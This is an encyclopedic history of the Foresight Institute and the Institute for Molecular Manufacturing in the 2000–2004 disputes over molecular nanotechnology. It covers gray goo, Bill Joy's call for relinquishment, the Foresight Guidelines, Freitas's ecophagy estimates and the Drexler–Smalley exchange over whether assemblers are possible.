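# The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in the nanotechnology risk disputes of 2000 to 2004

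## Molecular manufacturing, gray goo and the two institutes before 2000

In 2000 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing (IMM) were two small nonprofits in Palo Alto, California. Both had formed around the ideas of the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who believed that people would someday build machines out of individual molecules and use them to make nearly everything else. Over the next four years two well-known critics attacked that idea. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought it was too dangerous to pursue. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, said it was impossible and complained that talk of its dangers was frightening the public. Both men were criticizing ideas that Drexler had mostly published by 1992.

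### What Drexler proposed

Drexler's goal was molecular manufacturing, also called molecular nanotechnology, in which machines would build large products by placing reactive molecules with atomic precision. In ordinary chemistry, a chemist mixes substances and lets random thermal motion bring the molecules together. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) likens this to shaking a bag of electronic parts and pulling out a working radio. Mixing works because some molecules have matching shapes and charges and stick together in a particular arrangement, but it gives the chemist little control over where each atom ends up. In Drexler's scheme, a machine holds each molecule, carries it to a chosen spot and makes it react there, a process called mechanosynthesis.

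Drexler first made the case for molecular manufacturing in 1981, in a short paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Living cells already run on molecular machines, most of them proteins. Drexler argued that chemists who learned to design new proteins could build molecular machines, then use those to build better ones. Drexler's book for general readers, *Engines of Creation* (1986), popularized the idea of an assembler, a molecular machine that guides chemical reactions by positioning molecules and can build a copy of itself. Drexler imagined assemblers growing a rocket engine in a vat, and others that would work like seeds, using sunlight and ordinary materials to grow into almost anything.

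Drexler wrote that assemblers would make "virtually anything from common materials without labor," a passage the philosopher George Khushf quotes in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology* (2004). Some readers took "anything" literally. Drexler has since said that the idea does not include a universal assembler. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, found support for him in his 1986 book, which says the technology "will not be able to build everything that could exist."

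Diamond is the clearest example of how mechanosynthesis might work. Heat makes molecules jiggle, so a molecular arm must be very stiff to hold its tip in place, and diamond is the stiffest material available. MIT Technology Review describes an arm of a few million atoms, about 100 nanometers long (a nanometer is a billionth of a meter), working on a diamond surface in a vacuum or an inert gas. A layer of hydrogen atoms keeps the surface from reacting. The arm lowers a tool that strongly attracts hydrogen and pulls off two neighboring atoms, leaving two open bonds. It then brings up a second tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms, which bond to the open sites and break away from the tool. The carbon stays in place because the reaction releases far more energy than the jiggling supplies. A third tool can cap any remaining open bonds with hydrogen. Repeating these steps many times would build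 a diamond part to a planned design.

Nobody could do molecular manufacturing in the 1990s. An assembler of hundreds of millions of atoms would require an error rate below one in a billion operations, while chemists consider one in a hundred good for a reaction. Building a molecular arm also required a molecular arm. The proposed solution was to make a crude first arm with something else, perhaps an improved version of the microscopes that could already move single atoms. IBM scientists had used one to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, at four degrees above absolute zero. The magazine estimated that useful products were a few decades away.

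Drexler answered the demand for detail with *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Eric Drexler*. Its chapters cover how far heat displaces a molecular part, how often errors and damage occur, how much energy the machinery wastes, and mechanosynthesis. The picture of production also changed, from assemblers loose in a vat to something closer to a factory. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, the opening chapter of a popular book from 1991, describes an automated plant with conveyor belts and swinging robot arms, shrunk a million times and sped up a million times. Such a system was later called a nanofactory. It is a stationary machine about the size of a desktop appliance, and its molecular fabricators take in prepared chemicals and follow instructions from outside.

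### Why the machines must multiply

A molecular arm is fast and makes almost nothing. One of Drexler's designs performs about a million placements a second, as Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, reports in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). Suppose that each placement adds one atom. Twelve grams of carbon, roughly a tablespoon of charcoal, contain about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so a single arm would need

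6 × 10²³ atoms ÷ 10⁶ atoms per second = 6 × 10¹⁷ seconds,

or about 19 billion years. That is longer than the age of the universe. A trillion arms working together would need about a week, and a trillion arms would take up only a few cubic millimeters.

The proposal therefore depends on having a trillion assemblers, and no human workforce could build them one at a time. In 1986 Drexler proposed self-replication, in which an assembler builds a working copy of itself, both build copies, and the number doubles with each round. Forty doublings turn one device into about a trillion. Freitas estimates that a basic self-contained assembler of some 70 million atoms would need at least 100 seconds per copy, so reaching a trillion would take at least a little over an hour. Self-replication also explains the promise of low cost. Potatoes contain complex molecular machinery but sell for less than a dollar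 a pound because they reproduce themselves.

The arithmetic of doubling also applies to a factory, since something has to make all the fabricators inside it. Freitas cites Drexler's calculation that a multistage manufacturing system could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. But a factory that can make the parts for another factory does not need to move around, find its own raw materials or carry its own plans, and Drexler later based his safety case on that difference. The machines proposed in 1986 were assemblers, and the arithmetic does not limit them to forty doublings.

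### Gray goo in the 1986 book

Fear of self-copying machines is older than Drexler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, traces it through fiction and essays back to the 1910s. Drexler added a mechanism and a comparison with biology in chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation*. Artificial "plants" with leaves no better than solar cells might crowd out real ones. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could eat anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." Drexler wrote that they could easily be too small and quick to stop, "at least if we make no preparation." People who followed the subject called this the gray goo problem. The replicators need not be gray or gooey; the name meant that a replicator could beat every living thing and still be worth less than crabgrass. Drexler concluded that "we cannot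 afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers."

Joy seems to have written the harsher sentence, often credited to Drexler, that says gray goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident." In Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), the essay that opened the public dispute, the sentence comes straight after the lines from Drexler, and Joy follows it with a wry "Oops." Freitas, writing the same month, put it inside a block quotation under Drexler's name. When Freitas and Merkle reprinted the passage four years later in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they left the sentence out. The misattribution matters because Drexler had worried less about accidents than about what people might do with the technology.

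He reasoned that engineers could make replicators tame. Living things have special equipment for evolving, such as the machinery that produces sperm and egg cells, and a designer could leave such equipment out. The first group to develop assemblers, which the book calls the leading force, would find it easy to make them "useful, harmless, and stable." Preventing their theft and abuse would be a greater problem, because the opponents would be intelligent.

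Drexler's safeguards follow from this. Most people would get limited assemblers, which copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all and make only what their program allows. Researchers who needed freely programmable ones would use sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. Each would have a workspace no wider than a human hair, layers of sensors, a shell of prestressed diamond, and a charge that would burn the contents at nearly the temperature of the sun's surface if anyone tried to break in. Designs would leave the laboratory only after a public safety review. The leading force could also destroy its records of how it had made the first assemblers. Drexler called these measures delaying tactics because he expected others to develop assemblers eventually. To prepare for that, he proposed active shields, defensive nanomachines that would hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood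 cells hunt germs.

The shields are the weakest part of Drexler's argument. He admitted that nobody could yet describe either the threats or the defenses accurately. He argued instead from analogies with cells, which have held off viruses for a billion years, and with defenders on home ground, who have stockpiles and allies. He granted that such defenses also fail often. He therefore assumed that the leading force would have a temporary but overwhelming military advantage, and that it might have automated engineering systems working a million times faster than human engineers. For a reader who doubts either assumption, only the analogies support the shields.

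Chapter 12 of *Engines of Creation* considers ways to stop the development of nanotechnology. Drexler argued that if individual researchers refused the work, others would carry it on, and that if a single country banned it, a less scrupulous one would take the lead. Writing during the Cold War, he compared a one-country ban to disarming alone against an enemy whom no resistance could defeat. He found a worldwide ban with inspections more promising and gave it more thought, but he saw problems that a ban on nuclear weapons would not have. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large plants, so treaty makers can define what they are banning and inspectors can look for it. Biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with its own medical or commercial benefits, so there is no obvious place to stop. Inspectors also could not find a microscopic replicator in somebody's basement. Enforcing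 a ban by conquest, he argued, would mean occupying nuclear powers and then trusting the conqueror forever.

The difficulty of inspection is also a problem for Drexler's own plan, because a leading force that cannot see into every laboratory cannot be sure that it leads. He replied that shields would face only what an attacker could gather in secret, which helps if the shields work. He did not favor rushing ahead. He warned that a secret American program might provoke a Soviet attack, and he wanted "selective, intelligently targeted delay" to hold off particular threats until defenses were ready. He saw a role for activists in this, "to help guide advance, not to halt it."

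### The two institutes

Drexler wrote in chapter 13 that if nobody could do much to slow the technology, "we can speed the growth of foresight." The same chapter proposes a fact forum, a refereed public procedure in which opposing experts would argue over technical facts before anyone made policy on them. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, an educational body, in the year the book came out. It ran a series of conferences on molecular nanotechnology, published a newsletter, and awarded an annual Feynman Prize, named after the physicist Richard Feynman, who had suggested in a 1959 talk that people might one day arrange matter atom by atom.

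IMM was founded five years later, in 1991, to carry out research. It paid for the writing of *Nanosystems* and later of Freitas's *Nanomedicine* (1999), the first technical book on the medical uses of nanotechnology. Foresight's press release of June 2000, *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology*, lists both books among IMM's achievements. In February 1999, the two institutes jointly held the workshop that led to those guidelines.

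The same few people were involved in both institutes, but they held different posts. The author's note to Drexler's *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology* (2001) lists him as chairman of Foresight and a research fellow of IMM. Peterson was Foresight's president, and Neil Jacobstein was chairman of IMM. Merkle sat on Foresight's board of advisors but worked for Zyvex, as Freitas did in 2000. Zyvex, a Texas company, was an ally of the institutes but belonged to neither. Its head, Jim Von Ehr, publicly backed the guidelines. Khushf found it to be the only company with the stated goal of building assemblers.

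Molecular manufacturing had a narrow base of support. The institutes had sponsored the main technical works in its favor, and their officers and friends were its main defenders, although outside examiners had judged Drexler's thesis and a commercial scientific publisher had brought out the book. In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing* (1995), written for the research organization RAND, Nelson and Shipbaugh called its feasibility "a point of contention in both scientific and policy circles" and wanted much more basic research before anyone tried to settle the question. Jacobstein said in *Nanotechnology and molecular manufacturing*, a talk from around the start of 2000, that the argument had already moved on from whether it could be done to how and when. He said an informal poll of researchers pointed to some time between 2010 and 2020. Smalley's attack the following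 year suggests that its feasibility was still very much in dispute.

### A word with other owners

Drexler brought the word "nanotechnology" to a wide public in 1986. He recalls in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'* that he used it for Feynman's vision of tiny machines making atomically precise products. During the 1990s, many chemists, materials scientists and chip designers working with structures between 1 and 100 nanometers across began to call their work nanotechnology too. The chemist Paul Alivisatos remarked that all of biology arguably qualified by this measure. Jacobstein acknowledged in his talk that some chip-making and biotechnology counted as a form of nanotechnology.

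Federal funding sped up the change in what "nanotechnology" meant. A 1999 report from the US government's National Science and Technology Council had the subtitle *Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, which resembled Foresight's own promotional language. In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a federal program to fund nanoscale research of nearly every kind, and by 2003 the government was spending $774 million a year on the field. Khushf reports that some researchers redescribed their projects to qualify, and that most of the work under the new label was valuable but quite conventional. Khushf was not neutral, since he preferred the NNI's definition to Drexler's, but Drexler came to much the same view. In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-making organization, he said that "nanotechnology" now often refers to substantially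 unrelated work in materials science and device fabrication.

After 2000, thousands of scientists who had never tried to build an assembler had grants, laboratories and reputations tied to the word "nanotechnology." The public still connected the word with Drexler's machines, including gray goo. Drexler wanted the NNI to pay for molecular manufacturing.

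## Bill Joy's call to give up the technology, and the institutes' answer

Bill Joy learned to fear nanotechnology from Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which he recalled in his essay reading and enjoying in the 1980s. He liked to tell people about it and then give them homework, which was to use nanotechnology to create a vampire and, for extra credit, an antidote. In October 1989 he told the first Foresight conference on nanotechnology that scientists could not simply do their science and ignore the ethics. Physicists then convinced him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon, and he moved on to the software that became Java.

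Joy changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of a circuit, had become practical. Joy reread *Engines of Creation* and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its section on dangers. Some of Drexler's safeguards now seemed naive to him. On October 2, 1999, he gave a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). *Wired* magazine published the full essay in its April 2000 issue.

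Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. Hasslacher's news was weak evidence for that, because a molecular circuit can't build things out of molecules as an assembler would. Foresight's circle had little reason to object to the date, though, since Jacobstein's informal poll had produced dates just as early.

### Joy's case

Joy wrote about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because the products of all three might copy themselves. He pointed out that one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He had spent 25 years working on computer networks, where runaway copying might take down a machine or a service, but in the physical world it could do far more damage.

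Joy also thought that the new technologies would give this power to many more people. Building an atomic bomb had required rare materials and closely guarded secrets. For the new technologies, he wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," so an individual or a small group could cause a catastrophe. Companies were doing most of the work, for profit, and nobody could take back an idea once it was public. He added that destructive uses of nanotechnology were much easier to create than constructive ones. An attacker would not have to be suicidal, because a device might affect only one region or only people with certain genes.

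Joy compared Drexler's active shield to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. He worried less that the shield would fail than that it would develop "autoimmune problems" and attack the biosphere itself, which he said nothing could prevent. He did not explain how this would happen. Still, a shield would have to distinguish threats from harmless things all over the planet, faster than any person could check its decisions, and it seems fair to expect its designers to show that it could.

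Joy saw relinquishment as the only remaining option. By this he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He wrote that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that invents them is arming its enemies. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a much larger scale and extending to companies and computer networks. He admitted that people would lose some privacy and companies some of their secrets. He also wanted scientists to take something like a Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He did not list the research he wanted stopped.

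The people around the two institutes accepted much of Joy's argument, including that self-replicating machines were coming and could do terrible harm. They disagreed with him about whether a ban could restrain people who refused to obey it, and whether the technology would help attackers or defenders more.

### Whether a ban could hold

Ralph Merkle gave the institutes' best-known answer in an interview with *Ubiquity*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. The Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* quotes him as saying that relinquishment, "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all." If a ban is 99.99 percent effective, he argued, the 0.01 percent who ignore it will be the ones who develop the technology. Merkle dates the interview to June 27, 2000. The Foresight Guidelines, which he had helped revise, had made the same argument with the same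 numbers two weeks earlier.

The argument holds only if the 0.01 percent can succeed by themselves. Freitas, who was on Merkle's side, doubted that this would be easy. He wrote that replicators able to eat the living world would emerge only after long, deliberate effort and were very unlikely to arise by accident alone. If he was right, an imperfect ban might delay the danger for a long time, and Drexler himself had wanted to delay particular threats. Joy's example of biological weapons also suggests a reply to Merkle. If the first device is very hard to build but easy to copy, responsible researchers who go ahead do the hardest part of the work for everyone else.

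Joy weakened that reply by insisting that small groups would need only knowledge to use the technologies. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this point against him on April 1, 2000, at a Stanford symposium where Joy and Merkle also spoke. In the transcript of his talk, organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec agrees with Joy that the technologies need no special materials and can work on a small scale, so he considers the possibility of stopping them "essentially zero." He adds that companies would continue anyway, because even a slightly better process lets one firm grow at another's expense.

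Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who had worked on the Guidelines, criticized the treaty that Joy admired, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. In an article that the Foresight Institute excerpted in June 2000, he and a coauthor argued that nanotechnology research, like biological weapons research, could be done secretly, on small budgets and in places that are hard to spot, and that terrorists would have every reason to try. The history counts against Joy, because the convention had no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after signing it. Joy could answer that this shows the need for real inspections, which he had asked for.

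Inspections on that scale bothered Ray Kurzweil, an inventor allied with the institutes, whose predictions about robots had first alarmed Joy. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. According to a Pittsburgh newspaper report relayed by the Foresight Institute, he said at a Carnegie Mellon University debate that preventing the catastrophe Joy feared would basically mean stopping all technological development, probably under militaristic state control. That is a fair objection to a broad ban, but it has less force against a ban on one kind of machine, which is what Freitas eventually proposed.

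### The Foresight Guidelines

Foresight released its safety rules in June 2000, after Joy's essay, but the two institutes had started on them before he wrote it. Twelve people, including Drexler, Merkle, Jacobstein, Peterson and Reynolds, met in Monterey, California, on February 19–21, 1999 and agreed on a draft. Freitas criticized it, and Merkle and Jacobstein revised it. According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*, Joy accepted an invitation to discuss version 3.6 in May 2000 and made several constructive suggestions. He also appears with Drexler and Merkle in Foresight Institute's *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering* (2000). Version 3.7, the first public one, came out on June 14, and a later revision followed in October 2004.

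One of Joy's suggestions was to require developers to carry insurance, which may have been a stricter requirement than it sounds. In a footnote to his essay, Joy had cited David Forrest's argument that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so under strict liability nobody should develop nanotechnology at all. An insurer who took gray goo seriously would face the same problem. Version 3.7 is milder. It offers insurance discounts to organizations that certify that they follow the rules, and mentions insurance requirements only as a possible future means of enforcement.

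The central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The drafters suggested several ways to ensure this. A replicator might need an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, which it would run out of if it escaped. It might receive its instructions by broadcast and stop copying when the signal stopped. Designers could also route control signals through the whole device, so a broken-off piece would not work alone, and program the device to shut down on a set date.

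Some replicators might still carry their own blueprints. The drafters wanted developers to encrypt these so that any copying error would make them unreadable. A living thing with one altered gene usually still works, so natural selection can act on the change. A machine with an unreadable blueprint would probably fail, so replicators would have a hard time evolving. The drafters also wanted replicating systems to keep audit trails so that investigators could trace their origin.

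These are sensible precautions against accidents, but they don't stop a designer who leaves them out. The drafters knew this, and wanted to restrict the development tools to people who had agreed to the rules and give those who refused less access to patents, technology and markets. In the Foresight Institute's press release, Jim Von Ehr of Zyvex wanted funding agencies, "even military ones," to demand a pledge before giving out money. Such pressure works on people who want grants or customers, but a terrorist group needs neither, and a secret government program can fund itself. Merkle's 0.01 percent is therefore as much a problem for voluntary rules as for a ban.

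The drafters took as their precedent the rules that the US National Institutes of Health had issued about 25 years earlier for recombinant DNA, meaning genes that scientists have spliced together. The Foresight Institute notes that privately funded researchers kept submitting their experiments for review even though they did not have to. This is good evidence that scientists will follow voluntary rules they respect, but it does not help much in predicting what an enemy would do. The drafters also considered adding nanotechnology to the weapons treaties, saw reasonable arguments on both sides, and as a group endorsed no treaty.

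The institutes' plan for dealing with people who refused the rules was still much the same as Drexler's in 1986. Merkle said in the June press release that democratic countries should pursue vigorous research under public oversight, partly to get ahead of secret work by undemocratic regimes.

### Attack and defense

Developing nanotechnology first helps only if the leader can then defend everyone else. Joy raised this with Merkle at the Stanford symposium in April, asking whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive. An audience member wrote in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) that Merkle "fudged" his reply, but the writer plainly liked Joy better, so the charge needs some caution. Moravec did offer an answer in his talk, according to organism.earth. He said that if someone released an engineered disease, there might be considerable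 damage, but a thousand times as many people would then work on stopping it as had worked on making it.

Freitas tried to settle the matter with numbers. His paper cites Joy's essay and carries the date April 2000, though it also cites messages from early May. Foresight put it on its website. He began with a single replicator weighing 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg and asked how soon its descendants could consume the biosphere. By his estimate, all living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and contain enough carbon for 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of diamond-like machines. If the population grows exponentially, its mass M after a time t is

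M = M₀ e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the time a replicator takes to produce its own mass. Taking τ as 100 seconds and solving for t gives

t = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) = 100 × ln(7 × 10³²) ≈ 100 × 76 = 7,600 seconds,

or a little over two hours. The formula assumes that every new part starts work the moment it is ready. If each machine had to be complete before it could help, the population would need about 109 doublings, which would take around three hours.

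Distance would slow the spread of replicators, but a determined attacker could overcome this by releasing them at many points. Replicators drifting on the wind at 10 meters per second from a single release point would need nearly a month to cover the Earth. Freitas calculated that they would need about 40 minutes if released from a million evenly spaced points.

Heat is a much stricter limit. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it as something like diamond gives off energy, which Freitas put at about 100 megajoules per kilogram for designs that do not aim at efficiency. For 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by warming up and radiating more of it into space. If it were 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than sunlight supplies, so losing the heat would take

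5 × 10²³ joules ÷ 10¹⁶ watts = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or roughly 20 months. Freitas chose 4°C because he thought that climate scientists would notice that much warming at once. Replicators in more of a hurry would run hotter and be easier to spot by satellite. If they heated the planet to the boiling point of water, they would start to ruin their own food.

The 20 months therefore depends on how much heat the replicators release and how much warming they can tolerate. Freitas calculated the shortest time that the last doubling could take in various cases:

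| Heat released per kilogram built | Earth warms 4°C | Earth warms 19°C | Water boils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 20 months | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 3 hours | 17 minutes |

Drexler had suggested that 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it and thought a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would probably be wasteful.

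Two readers who took gray goo seriously were not reassured. In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), posted on May 13, the programmer Hal Finney thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to the debate but objected to the 20-month estimate. He argued that the goo would need that long only if it had to consume the whole biosphere undetected, and that people would notice the loss of New York. Finney preferred another of Freitas's cases, in which replication causes 19°C of warming and the heat-limited part of the growth lasts about seven months. He pointed out that this part would last only three weeks if replication used 10 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas was assuming that nanotechnology would be less efficient than green plants, an odd assumption for people who usually expected it to outperform biology.

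Six days later, Peter McCluskey argued in *New paper on Grey Goo problem* (2000) that the goo would not need to convert everything it killed. It could turn a tenth of the local plants and animals into new replicators and store the rest in a "stomach," which might let the destruction spread ten times as fast for the same amount of heat. This seems the more damaging objection, since killing forests would be a catastrophe even if most of the dead matter were never converted. Freitas had partly anticipated it. He discussed attackers that first build up their numbers quietly and then switch to pure destruction, and he conceded that defenders would lose most of their advantages at the switch.

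He thought that until then defenders would have three advantages. They could stockpile machines, they would not have to reproduce while fighting, and it usually takes less effort to wreck a complicated machine than to build one. Finney found this ironic, because people usually argued that the attacker has the advantage, since he is free to destroy while the defender has something to protect. Both critics complained that Freitas treated detection as the hard part. McCluskey's counterexamples were AIDS, wildfires and military invasions, where early warning is often not enough. Freitas does not seem to have published a reply to either critic.

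In his own paper, Freitas imagined a harder case for his position, in which airborne replicators living on sunlight and carbon dioxide spread until they darkened the sky. Instruments could already detect them when they blocked one percent of the sunlight, but they would cover the whole Earth about three and a half hours later. Freitas hoped that better dust monitors would catch them sooner. Defenders would then launch 88 kg of nonreplicating robots from each of a million sites, roughly one per town, where the robots would have to be in place beforehand. The robots would sweep the air with a fine net in about a day.

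Freitas's plan for guarding living things also needs a very advanced defense. About 10²¹ microscopic robots would enter every cell on Earth, except bacteria, once a year and search it for intruders for 100 seconds. Finney noted that the plan assumes defenders this capable but attackers that cannot match the efficiency of a plant, and he thought gray goo could wipe out the world ten times over before anyone finished the system. The system also closely resembles the kind of shield Joy feared. Freitas's calculations show that physics limits gray goo, but they do not show that defenders would win.

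Along with defenses such as satellites to watch the Earth for hot spots and a long research program on countermeasures, Freitas called for "an immediate international moratorium" on building non-biological replicators that forage for themselves. Computer simulations could continue, and he pointed to the broadcast design as a safe alternative. This was a limited form of relinquishment, and Merkle's 0.01 percent could ignore it too. But it was much easier to define than what Joy wanted, and it would have left most of molecular manufacturing alone.

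### Joy after the essay

Accounts of Joy's later views differ. He helped with the Guidelines in May 2000, which suggests he had come to accept voluntary rules. But Foresight Institute reported that in mid-June, the day after it published them, the journal *Nature* ran an article that ended with Joy calling Drexler "naive" about the dangers. At the Carnegie Mellon debate, Joy wanted some limits on the information that individuals can get. Later in 2000, Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reported that he had renewed his call for checks on both the development and the spread of harmful technology, and had remarked that nobody would want everyone to have a nuclear weapon in the garage on a bad day.

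Joy may have come to put slightly more weight on who gets dangerous knowledge and slightly less on whether anyone should look for it. He left Sun in September 2003. When Spencer Reiss interviewed him that December for *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he was still talking about reckless science and runaway technology.

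## Drexler and Smalley on whether molecular assemblers are possible

Richard Smalley answered that the machines Joy feared could not exist. Smalley had won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules), and he had campaigned for a national nanotechnology program. In comments for a US government report on the social effects of nanotechnology, he called nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy." The Foresight Institute relayed these comments to its readers in *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*.

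Smalley gave his scientific reasons in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in the September 2001 issue of Scientific American. In *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics* (2001), Hal Finney copied parts of it to a mailing list and remarked that it had nothing new for people who already knew Smalley's criticisms, but the article brought those criticisms to a far larger audience.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

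Smalley agreed with Drexler that assemblers would need to replicate themselves, and for the same reason. The philosopher Otávio Bueno, in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology* (2004), quotes Smalley's calculation that even at a billion atoms a second, a single assembler would take millions of years to make an ounce of anything. But Smalley denied that anyone could build the first assembler.

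Smalley argued that using a robot arm to add an atom to a structure would run into two fundamental problems. He called the first "fat fingers." The electrons that hold atoms together respond to every atom nearby, so the arm would have to control the neighboring atoms as well as the new one. Smalley put the number of atoms taking part in an ordinary reaction at five to 15, in a space about a nanometer across, and imagined one more arm for each of them. The tips of those arms would also be made of atoms, so they could not all fit. The second problem, "sticky fingers," was that an atom would bond to the arm carrying it and often fail to detach in the right place.

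Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American* reports that IMM posted replies to Smalley and to the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who had written in the same issue. The reply to Smalley had eight authors, among them Drexler, Merkle, Freitas, Peterson and Jacobstein. Freitas and Merkle later addressed Smalley's two problems in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They pointed out that many reactions involve only two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other to it, and 15 fingers are not needed. They also noted that both problems are objections to mechanosynthesis and would apply equally to a machine that never copied itself.

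Drexler and his colleagues answered Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection by citing the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells by joining amino acids in a programmed order. It holds each amino acid, attaches it and lets go. Since this molecular machine already avoids the sticking problem, the problem isn't fundamental. But the ribosome doesn't show that a machine could do the same with diamond, which is much stiffer and has more bonds to each atom.

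Merkle had a more direct answer, a calculation that he and a colleague had published in 1998. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes it. In the calculation, a tool carries a carbon atom on a double bond and lowers it onto a pair of atoms on a diamond surface, where it attaches without an energy barrier. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond, and pulls away, which breaks the other half and leaves the carbon on the surface. If the calculation is right, the tool can hold the atom firmly enough to carry it and still release it.

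### Drexler's open letters

Drexler resumed the argument on April 16, 2003 with an open letter that he also sent to several dozen researchers, officials and journalists. He accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, never manipulating individual atoms, and that assemblers therefore did not need "Smalley fingers." He ended by quoting Smalley's own 2000 remark about scientists' predictions: "if they say it's impossible, they're probably wrong."

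Smalley promised to respond within a few weeks. When he had not done so by July 2, Drexler published a second letter, *Toward closure* (2003), which compared three of Smalley's statements. In 1999 Smalley had told a Senate committee that people would learn to build things "one atom at a time." In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take magic fingers. But in March 2003 he told the president's science advisers that the ultimate nanotechnology builds one atom at a time.

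Smalley's view of building things "atom by atom" probably stayed the same throughout. The phrase can describe a product in which every atom is where the designer wanted it, or a method of picking up atoms separately, and he seems to have praised the first and rejected the second. Drexler wanted only the first, and on that point Smalley's 2001 article misread his proposal. But Drexler's denial that he had proposed handling atoms separately was a little too sweeping. The best-known scheme for building diamond includes a tool that pulls single hydrogen atoms off the surface, and a reader of *Engines of Creation* could understandably have pictured tiny hands moving atoms.

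### The exchange of December 2003

*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed the April letter on December 1, 2003, along with three more letters. In his introduction to *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) asked whether devices that position atoms and molecules for precise reactions "in almost any environment" are physically possible. By then Drexler was defending a narrower idea, a factory whose working parts are sealed off from the environment.

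Smalley began his reply by apologizing for any offense and praising *Engines of Creation*, which had started him in nanotechnology. He was glad they agreed that fingers could not place single atoms. He then argued that molecules would be even harder to handle, because each contains several atoms and would need more fingers to keep them from going astray. This is the weakest step in his case, because bonds already hold a molecule's atoms together. Drexler made this point in his next letter, and Smalley did not dispute it.

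Smalley then asked a better question, which was what an assembler would have if it had no fingers. Drexler had described assemblers as "like enzymes and ribosomes," meaning only that they have no fingers, but Smalley took him to mean that they would use something like enzymes as tools. Bueno reads the phrase the same way. Smalley asked where the enzymes would come from, how the nanobot would replace damaged ones, and what they could make. He wrote that enzymes work in water and that living things have never used them to make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminum or titanium. If Drexler had in mind an enzyme-like chemistry that needed no water, Smalley wrote, it had eluded chemists for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

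Foresight later replied that Smalley was 19 years out of date. In 1984 the chemists A. Zaks and A. M. Klibanov had shown that many enzymes work in organic solvents with little or no water, and some can act on vapors with no liquid. Smalley was therefore wrong to say that enzymes can only work in water. This does little to show that enzymes could make steel, though, because they still make the same sorts of molecules in a dry solvent.

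In the third letter, Drexler wrote that his nanofactories contain no enzymes, living cells or swarms of nanobots. This turned most of Smalley's questions about damage and errors into questions of factory engineering, which Drexler proposed to handle with spare parts and safety margins. He argued that most unwanted reactions happen because molecules in a liquid bump into the wrong partners, and that a machine prevents this by controlling which molecules meet and at what angle. For well-chosen reactants, he expected about a million operations a second, with the reliability of switches in a computer.

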